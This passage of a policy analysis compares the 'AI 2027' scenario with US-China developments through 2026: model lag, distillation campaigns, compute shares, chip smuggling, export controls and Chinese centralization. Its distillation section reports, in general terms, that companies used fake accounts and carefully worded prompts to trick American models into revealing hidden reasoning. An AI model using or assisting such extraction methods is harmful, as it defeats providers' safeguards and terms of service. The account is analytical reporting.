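Developers can aim their training at well-known benchmarks without cheating. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many companies, including American ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. He considers GLM-5.3's published scores real but thinks the model is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its best American rivals. If so, a user with unusual tasks would notice a wider gap than the one in benchmark scores.

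There are also errors in the other direction. AISI thinks it underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But it considers this effect small, whereas CAISI's choice of tests increased the estimated lag from two months to eight.

A lag of six to eight months among released models is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2026. That is close to the six months in *AI 2027*, but the scenario's figure is for models inside the companies. If American companies release models a few months after building them, China was probably somewhat further behind than the scenario assumed. The main uncertainty is the length of that delay, which varies by model.

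### Distillation campaigns against American models

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over Chinese companies that extract answers from American models on a large scale, against the owners' terms and often through fake accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed account of how this works.

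According to CNAS, a developer can use a stronger model in four ways:

- to write new training data, such as worked examples of difficult tasks;
- to reveal the step-by-step reasoning behind its answers, which the weaker model then learns to imitate;
- to find errors and duplicates in data the developer already has;
- to grade the weaker model's attempts at problems that no simple program can mark.

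American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning, but carefully worded prompts can still trick a model into showing it.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said one network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but didn't name who was behind it. OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to GSMinfo, Anthropic later raised its count of suspicious exchanges to almost 200 million and said Alibaba and Z.ai might also be involved.

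Lambert estimates that the original 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Split equally among the three companies, that is 50 to 133 billion tokens each, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. This is a lot of data, though not larger "by orders of magnitude," as CNAS concludes. CNAS also expects that much more went undetected.

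Outsiders can't inspect the companies' logs. Distillation requests are also hard to count because much of the traffic passes through Chinese resellers of blocked American models. The largest reseller of Claude access has made over 50,000 sales. Its customers include people who want help with programming or translation, and CNAS says their requests are hard to tell apart from a distillation campaign, so the totals may include some ordinary use. The accusers also have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

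Still, the accusations have some support from outside the companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate documents and job ads and concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. CNAS cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts." He may have meant distillation, but the quotation doesn't mention it. In April, five months before the security agencies' warning, the White House science office also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns."

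The Chinese companies have denied the accusations or declined to comment. Moonshot said K3's performance came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation. Reuters has since reported that Moonshot switched to collecting answers from Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. Some Chinese commentators reject the wider American argument. The editors' introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of another CNAS report, calls the report a product of confrontational thinking, written to persuade Washington to hold China back.

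### How much distillation helps

Nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much of their progress comes from distillation. A direct test would require training the same large model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the necessary data isn't available. Epoch has made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found that distillation improved a model's scores on particular benchmarks.

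CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if they gained nothing from it. That is persuasive evidence that distillation helps, but not that China would be far behind without it.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is also inconclusive evidence of distillation. Chinese models come close to American ones in coding and science but do worse on abstract puzzles. Coding skills may be easier to copy, but CNAS concedes that companies short of chips might also concentrate on coding because it makes money. K3's weak hacking results fit distillation, as The Decoder has suggested, because American companies block most requests for help with attacks, leaving few answers to copy. But K3's developer may also never have made hacking a priority.

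Z.ai and Moonshot had delays in late 2026, after defenses against distillation improved. New limits on renting chips came at almost the same time, so it's hard to tell which did more to slow the two companies.

### Copying answers and stealing weights

Distillation makes theft less attractive as long as American companies sell access to their best models. It bypasses all the security around their weights, and a company caught doing it loses only some accounts. But a thief gets the complete model, while a company that distills gets an imitation that may lack skills it didn't think to ask about. It also needs a good model of its own to train and the chips to train it.

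Chinese companies also can't distill a model that nobody outside its developer can use. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so DeepCent has no answers to learn from and has to steal the weights. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. As American companies hold back more, whether for safety or secrecy, Chinese companies can distill less and would gain more from theft.

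Imitation alone is also unlikely to take China into the lead. A model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, will mostly approach that model's level on the skills it copies. It can go further if its developer adds something, for example by using the American model to grade answers while the developer's own model searches for better ones. CNAS says only that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower." That fits the record so far, as every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American.

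Chinese companies that trail closely could still start an intelligence explosion. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and CNAS worries that distillation could bring Chinese companies to the point where AI speeds up their research. They would then depend less on American models' answers and more on their own models and chips. But an American company that reached that point half a year earlier could stop releasing its best models, as OpenBrain does. Chinese companies would then lose access to those models' answers just as the American lead began to compound.

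## Shares of world AI compute

A Chinese company that could no longer learn from American models' answers would have to rely on its own research, which takes chips. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has too few chips to catch OpenBrain even with stolen weights. The size of that handicap would depend on how much AI compute exists, each country's share of it, and how much of a country's total goes to a single project.

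### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), another supplement to the scenario, projects that world AI compute will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. This rate combines two trends. Each year, chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful, and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

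He expects advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit output. Packaging joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and HBM consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC has plenty of capacity for the processors themselves, since AI chips took up at most 3 percent of its two most advanced production lines in 2023.

The leading American company's share of the world's compute rises from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. The world total grows more than tenfold over the same period, so the company ends up with about 40 times as much compute as it started with. By then it needs only 6 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers. Another 35 percent goes to experiments that test their ideas, up from 4 percent in 2024.

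Dean expects China's share of world AI compute to stay about the same, but he expects China to devote more of it to AGI development. He estimates that a fifth of Chinese AI compute went to AGI development in late 2024, though elsewhere in the same paper he says 40 percent. He expects this to reach 90 percent by the end of 2027, as China combines its companies' efforts.

### Whose compute counts as Chinese

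The AI Futures Project's texts give different figures for China's share of world AI compute. The story gives 12 percent in 2026 and 10 percent in August 2027. Dean's supplement gives 14 percent at the end of 2024 and 13 percent at the end of 2027, though its summary gives 12. *Why America Wins* gives China 15 percent, the United States 75 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and forecasts little change through 2027.

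Some of this is rounding, but the figures also depend on whether chips are counted by owner, location or use. Counting by use assigns a chip to whoever runs programs on it, including customers who rent it from abroad. Dean estimated that China's four largest technology companies owned 9 percent of world compute at the end of 2024. His 14 percent is for use, and includes about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China. Much of that was in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thought Chinese companies were probably using it there or smuggling it home.

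Among American companies, the amount of AI compute owned can differ greatly from the amount used. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But Google rents much of that to other companies and uses some of the rest for things like recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had the use of only 1.6 million. OpenAI had the use of slightly more than DeepMind but owned very little.

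The share of compute that a country's companies use matters most for a race to AGI, because a company can train a model on rented chips. This share is also the hardest to measure, and it is less secure when it depends on renting, because Washington can put pressure on the companies that rent out the chips.

### How much one project could have

A project's compute is the world stock multiplied by its country's share and by *concentration*, the fraction of the country's compute that goes to that project. For China at the end of 2027, Dean's figures give 100 million × 13 percent × 90 percent, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. The leading American company has 20 million, and would have 50 million under the story's Defense Production Act plan, which raises its share of the world stock to 50 percent.

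The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation at the end of 2027 | Chinese project | Leading US project | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 11.7 million | 20 million | 1.7 times |
| China has 10 percent of world compute | 9 million | 20 million | 2.2 times |
| China has 5 percent of world compute | 4.5 million | 20 million | 4.4 times |
| Washington merges US companies' compute | 11.7 million | 50 million | 4.3 times |
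| China doesn't pool its chips, and its leading company has 1 percent of world compute | 1 million | 20 million | 20 times |

The last row uses DeepSeek's share in early 2025, which the AI Futures Project put at barely 1 percent. China's biggest technology companies own more compute than that, though they don't use all of it for AGI. Even if the share were 2 percent, the American advantage would be tenfold. So the close race in *AI 2027* depends much more on China pooling its chips than on whether its national share is 10 or 13 percent.

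Harithas similarly argues in his CSIS paper that China doesn't need as much compute as the United States, only enough in one place for one laboratory to keep up. When he wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips. He thought China could already match that and might keep pace as clusters grew to 500,000 or more, but couldn't once a single model needed millions of chips.

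The calculation probably overstates the capacity of a pooled Chinese project, because it treats all chips as interchangeable. China's stock is a mixture of Huawei chips, weakened Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and smuggled chips, spread over many sites. Training one model on such a mixture is harder than training it on a single large cluster of identical chips.

### How the forecast compares with 2025 and 2026

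Dean's forecast has held up well on the American side. Most of the later figures below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| | *AI 2027* and its supplement | Later estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million of them running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million, at the growth Epoch expected in May |
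| Leading company's stock, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's power use, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts (OpenAI's own forecast) |

The largest error is in spending, which is about a year ahead of Dean's forecast. The leading company started out smaller than in the story. Epoch's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.3 to 2.2 million, below OpenBrain's 2.5 million.

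OpenAI has been catching up, though. It had 10 to 15 percent of the compute then running in the world, and its compute had been growing fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. If both rates lasted another two years, OpenAI would have 18 to 27 percent at the end of 2027, a range that includes Dean's 20 percent. Google could reach that share sooner by giving DeepMind all its chips. Epoch doubts that such growth can continue for long, because the leading companies can take only a limited share from others.

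The figures for China are lower than Dean's. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips and counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, although smaller Chinese makers also sell AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a separate estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

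CSIS gives China a much larger share. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, which puts China at almost a quarter of the two countries' total. But the paper counts weak and strong chips equally, and its projection included nearly 2 million Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. Washington later restricted the H20, the main model among them.

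No one has a good measurement of how much AI compute Chinese companies use. If 10 percent of the world's compute was in China at the end of 2025, Chinese companies would have needed to rent about 600,000 H100-equivalents abroad to reach Dean's 13 percent. That seems possible, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million were available to rent commercially, and 600,000 is about 7 percent of that.

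By Epoch's figures, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A project that pooled 90 percent of them would have had 1.8 million, about as many as OpenAI.

No known Chinese site comes close to that. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and only about the size of the leading American clusters when Harithas wrote. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. China may have larger clusters that outsiders haven't identified.

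### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute into China through the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of that range, most of China's compute would have been smuggled.

Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The US agency that enforces the controls had a budget of about $200 million in 2025, when the AI Futures Project criticized it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was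 probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls.

Still, smuggling on this scale can't give China as much compute as the United States. Even 1.6 million H100-equivalents was less than a third of what Google owned at the time.

Renting is simpler, and American rules generally allowed it until November 2026. A Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data center on Nvidia chips that no one could legally ship to China. On November 16 the Trump administration moved to bar advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies thought this could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in sales the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

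At Dean's prices of $15,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent, Jefferies' figure comes to 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents. Chinese customers might have used only part of that, but the figure suggests that renting was on course to add more to Chinese compute than smuggling had. Nvidia said it expected no loss of revenue, because it had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. If Nvidia is right, the chips will go to other customers and China's share of world compute will fall.

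### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

China's other option is to make its own chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper, but its output is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million.

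Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, it would reach only 11 percent.

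The processors are a problem too. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's *yield*, the share of its processors that work, also seems to be low. One defect can ruin a processor, and a larger processor is more likely to contain one. This is probably why Huawei reduced the area of its processors from about 665 to 400 square millimeters.

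SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about SMIC. It estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei would need at most 20,000. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. This is compatible with Epoch's view, because extra processors are of little use without memory.

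Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Epoch credits Huawei with 800,000. If the other 850,000, from other Chinese companies, were each half as powerful as an H100, they would have added about 2 percentage points to China's share of world compute at the end of 2025.

Chinese chips are also less useful than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

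Days after *AI 2027* came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its chips into one system. Critics of the scenario complained that Dean's section on chip production ignored China. They were right about that section, which covers TSMC and its suppliers. Dean does briefly mention, when he calculates China's share, that he expects large-scale Chinese production about three years behind Nvidia.

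The AI Futures Project replied that CloudMatrix didn't change the forecast. The system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's best server for the same performance, even though Huawei had built it with Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. Chinese companies were also spending only about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips. The 2026 figures support this reply, since Huawei's full-year output would be about 2 percent of a world stock of 40 million.

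### Export policy in 2025 and 2026

Washington and Beijing both limited China's legal purchases of AI chips. In 2025 the dispute was over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the American limits. Washington tightened its controls anyway, and Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

That December President Trump reversed course and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule that followed in January:

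- Shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Sales to China couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent party had to test the chips in the United States.
- The government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

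The tariff gave the government a share of the revenue, and critics questioned whether that was legal. Three people told The Information that the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Few H200s reached China, mainly because Beijing didn't want them. American rules let Chinese customers use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China let in the first H200s in August. Each buyer had an American license for up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

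By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, attributes the refusal to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so China was keeping out almost as much compute as smugglers had brought in through 2025.

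On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left as chief executive the week before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best. Beijing promised countermeasures against the new American rules on data centers abroad but didn't say what they would be.

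A different decision in Beijing could raise China's share quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would make up 5 to 7.5 percent of the likely world stock of AI compute at the end of 2026. Without large imports or much more foreign memory, China's share looks more likely to fall below 10 percent than to stay at Dean's 13 percent, because the rest of the world is adding compute so fast.

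### China's advantage in electricity

China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its government can plan power plants and data centers together. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* argues that this may let China expand faster in the long run, although American data centers still used more power in 2024 (between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours, compared with about 140 in China).

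An advantage in electricity is of limited use without chips to run on it. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a lack of electricity to hold the United States back by 2027 or 2028. In Dean's forecast, AI data centers in the United States need 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027, or about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. Finding that much power in three years is difficult, but a shortage would have to be severe to cancel the US's fivefold lead in chips.

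Cheap, plentiful power helps China use worse chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's data centers. At that rate, Dean's pooled Chinese project would draw about 25 gigawatts for its 12 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain uses to run 20 million. China could probably supply that much power, but by Epoch's estimates it couldn't make the chips in time.

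## Whether China is centralizing AGI research under the state

In *AI 2027*, China stays close behind OpenBrain because its government gathers the country's chips and best researchers into one project. If the chips stayed scattered, OpenBrain might have 20 times as much compute as DeepCent, China's leading company, which could then run few copies of a stolen Agent-2 and test few of their ideas. By December 2026 Beijing had taken much firmer control over which people, companies and models could leave China's AI industry. But the country's developers were still competing with each other, and there was no public sign of a merger.

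### The forecast in detail

In AI 2027, China's leader commits in mid-2026 to centralizing AI research under the state. The government first sets up a way for AI companies to share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, which pools their methods, datasets and compute. The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center and guarded offices and housing.

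In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, many of the collective's chips are outside the zone at first. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute in mid-2026, when the zone is new. The zone's own share of Chinese compute rises from zero at the end of 2025 to 40 percent in February 2027 and 70 percent in December 2027.

The zone can grow this fast because China's stock of chips is also growing fast. At 12 percent of Dean's world totals, China would have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and 5.6 million in February 2027. If 80 percent of the new chips went to the zone, it would have about a third of China's total by February, not far below the story's 40 percent. The government therefore wouldn't have to seize many chips from companies, as long as it controlled deliveries of new ones.

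Dean expects the single site and early state protection to help China secure its weights at SL5 a few months before the United States does. He doesn't expect China to keep its methods secret until it has stolen Agent-2, because before then Chinese developers are too far behind for their papers to help the Americans much, and they gain more by learning from each other.

China's open releases in 2026 are therefore consistent with the forecast. The full merger of research teams also isn't due until mid-2027. But the sharing arrangement should have existed by December 2026, and most new chips should have been going to one place by then.

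### Limits on researchers' travel

China has been restricting its AI researchers' travel in steps since 2025. That year, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advised leading researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the officials feared that travelers might reveal information about China's progress or that Washington might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

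In early 2026 travel controls became stricter at DeepSeek and then spread to other private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand in their passports. By May some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies needed official approval to go abroad. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* calls it unusual to apply them to private ones. Officials decided whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, regardless of rank.

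A regulation that took effect on September 15 allows exit bans on people who might endanger China's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. The list of people affected will probably grow, according to a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's report (吳, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, 2026).

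Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, attributes Beijing's travel limits to American companies offering some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. A government that planned to move its best researchers to a guarded zone would also want to stop them from leaving first, but Walsh's explanation is simpler. So far the researchers have stayed with their own companies, which still compete to hire them.

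### Control over deals and exports

Beijing also intervened in Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China that had moved to Singapore before the sale. In spring 2026 China told Meta to reverse the purchase, according to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives*. Officials reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation, and Beijing then limited American investment in sensitive technology companies.

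By October, Manus had raised $500 million after its split from Meta (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Beijing had kept the company out of American ownership without making it part of a national project.

In the summer, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16, the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI.

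China's draft export controls would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained on "important data," a legal term for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. They would cover such models with at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten world ranking on measures such as performance and usage. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. However, the rules would exempt technology that is already public and make licensing easier, in some cases automatic, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, describes an outright export ban for models trained on the most sensitive national data and for AI agents used in defense and core government work.

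Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, before the draft became law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing is gathering data to decide what to license. The rule also covers transfers of control to a foreign owner, so officials would learn of another sale like Manus's before it went through.

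### Money, data and chips

In February 2026, Xi Jinping told researchers, business leaders and officials at a technology park outside Beijing that China should make full use of its ability to pool resources for major undertakings. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ: Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, also reports that state-guided funds put over $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 to 2023. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025.

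The $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year, while private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. Beijing has also spread its support among many recipients. The park that Xi visited houses hundreds of companies, and the city offers them free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. That helps small companies compete, but a government short of chips for a single AGI project would have reason to keep the computing power for itself.

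National computing and data programs have a similar purpose. "Eastern Data, Western Compute" is a plan to build data centers in inland provinces with cheap power and connect them to the crowded east coast. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) tracks its progress across several hubs. In October 2026 the government launched the National Data Group, a state-owned company backed by state telecom operators and power utilities. It is supposed to combine data held by different regions and industries and develop a national market for it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The collective in AI 2027 pools data among AI developers, which nobody has reported the new company doing.

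Chip policy is the strongest evidence against the forecast. Beijing kept around 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which shows that it can control what companies buy. Those chips would have added almost a third to China's estimated stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that believed it was months behind in a decisive race would probably have let them in and sent them to its main project. Beijing protected its own chip industry instead, and the few H200s it admitted went to several companies.

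### Competition among Chinese developers

The number of serious Chinese developers grew in 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) were already releasing rival models when the phone maker Xiaomi, the game studio miHoYo and the delivery company Meituan joined them (Osawa, *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*). Each new developer needs chips and engineers that could otherwise have gone to a leading one.

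DeepSeek, the most obvious real-world basis for DeepCent, was raising at least $12 billion in October, with Tencent backing the round. Tencent also makes models, so this is the closest thing to a link between two leading developers. But Peng describes it as fundraising, and a company about to become part of a state project would have trouble finding private investors.

Chinese developers already learn from each other's published work without a state order, so the first stage of the forecast, in which companies share methods, had partly happened before mid-2026. But publishing research doesn't pool the companies' chips, and a company can hold back its latest methods while it uses them to compete.

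### Loose steering or a hidden project

The simplest explanation is that Beijing steers private companies and guards against leaks but lets the companies compete. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls this "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism." It explains why the state polices the same companies it supplies with computing power and data. In September, for example, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to the Ukrainian news report *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA).

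Official policy on open models is also mixed. In a July speech, Xi called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. Openness has won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, which is a practical reason to keep the models open. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October export rules as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases but is choosing not to for now.

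A secret project is harder to rule out. Huawei's data center at Horinger holds only about 4 percent of China's estimated stock, and outsiders don't know where most of the rest is. A hidden cluster of a few hundred thousand chips would fit these figures. A project that had used half of China's compute since mid-2026, as in the story, is much less likely. It would have left too little for the companies, which kept releasing strong models that summer and autumn while serving customers. Z.ai and Moonshot did fall behind schedule late in the year, but new American limits on renting chips could explain the delays.

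### How quickly Beijing could change course

China's history gives some idea of how long a real mobilization takes. Its leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and tested one in October 1964. The last stage took less than two years, after a high-level commission under Premier Zhou Enlai took charge in late 1962. China can move faster when merging companies it already owns. Its two big state-owned train makers announced a merger at the end of 2014 and completed it by mid-2015. AI companies would be harder to merge because they have private owners and some of their researchers might quit or go abroad. But they already have working laboratories, whereas the bomb program had to build an industry from scratch.

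Beijing showed in 2026 that it can act quickly when it wants to forbid something. Export registration began on the day of the announcement. Companies could start sharing methods almost as fast, and the government could order them to lend computing time to a national project within weeks. This arrangement would resemble the collective in *AI 2027* before most of its chips are in the Centralized Development Zone, and it would be less useful than one large site for training a single model.

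Filling a large site with chips would take longer. Epoch AI's figures for China's chip stock and Huawei's output imply that China would start 2027 with about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei's output then stayed the same and 80 percent of it went to one site, that site would need more than three years to reach 40 percent of China's compute. Rising output, other Chinese chipmakers and smuggling would shorten that time. But at close to these rates, Beijing couldn't rely on new deliveries as it does in the story and would have to take chips from companies.

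As a shortcut, China could combine the H200s in Hong Kong into a cluster about seven times as powerful as Horinger and half as powerful as SpaceX's Colossus 2. American limits on renting chips abroad may also make pooling more attractive, because companies that lose their foreign data centers will depend more on chips whose supply Beijing controls.

### Signs of consolidation

The clearest sign of centralization would be one enormous site. By the story's figures, the Tianwan zone would have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2. If it needed as much power per unit of compute as Horinger does, it would draw almost 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. A site that size would be very hard to hide, though several smaller ones might escape notice.

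Other signs would concern the companies:

- Alibaba, ByteDance and other large buyers stop receiving new Chinese chips, or Beijing releases the H200s to a single user.
- Well-known researchers at several rival companies leave or stop publishing at around the same time.
- A state body takes a controlling stake in DeepSeek or another leading developer, or puts several of them under one management.

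An end to open releases would be weaker evidence of centralization. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, also by Webster, suggests watching for companies that switch from publishing their best models to releasing only closed ones, and for government-required limits built into open models. But Alibaba has already kept some of its best models closed, apparently for business reasons, and export rules could make other companies do the same while they continue to compete. If several developers closed their models at once and their new chips also went to one place, consolidation would be a much more likely explanation.

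## Whether China's leaders see AGI as a race to win

In the "China Wakes Up" chapter of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.), China's General Secretary commits to AGI in mid-2026 because hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He had held back until then, hoping to strengthen manufacturing and avoid what he considered American post-industrial decadence.

People who describe China as racing to AGI usually combine three claims: China wants to lead the world in AI, its leaders think AGI is near, and they think the first country to build it will win. A government can want the best AI industry for the same reasons it wants the best car industry, without believing that AGI is near or that the first country to build it will win. The hawks' warning depends on all three claims.

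### Leadership in AI

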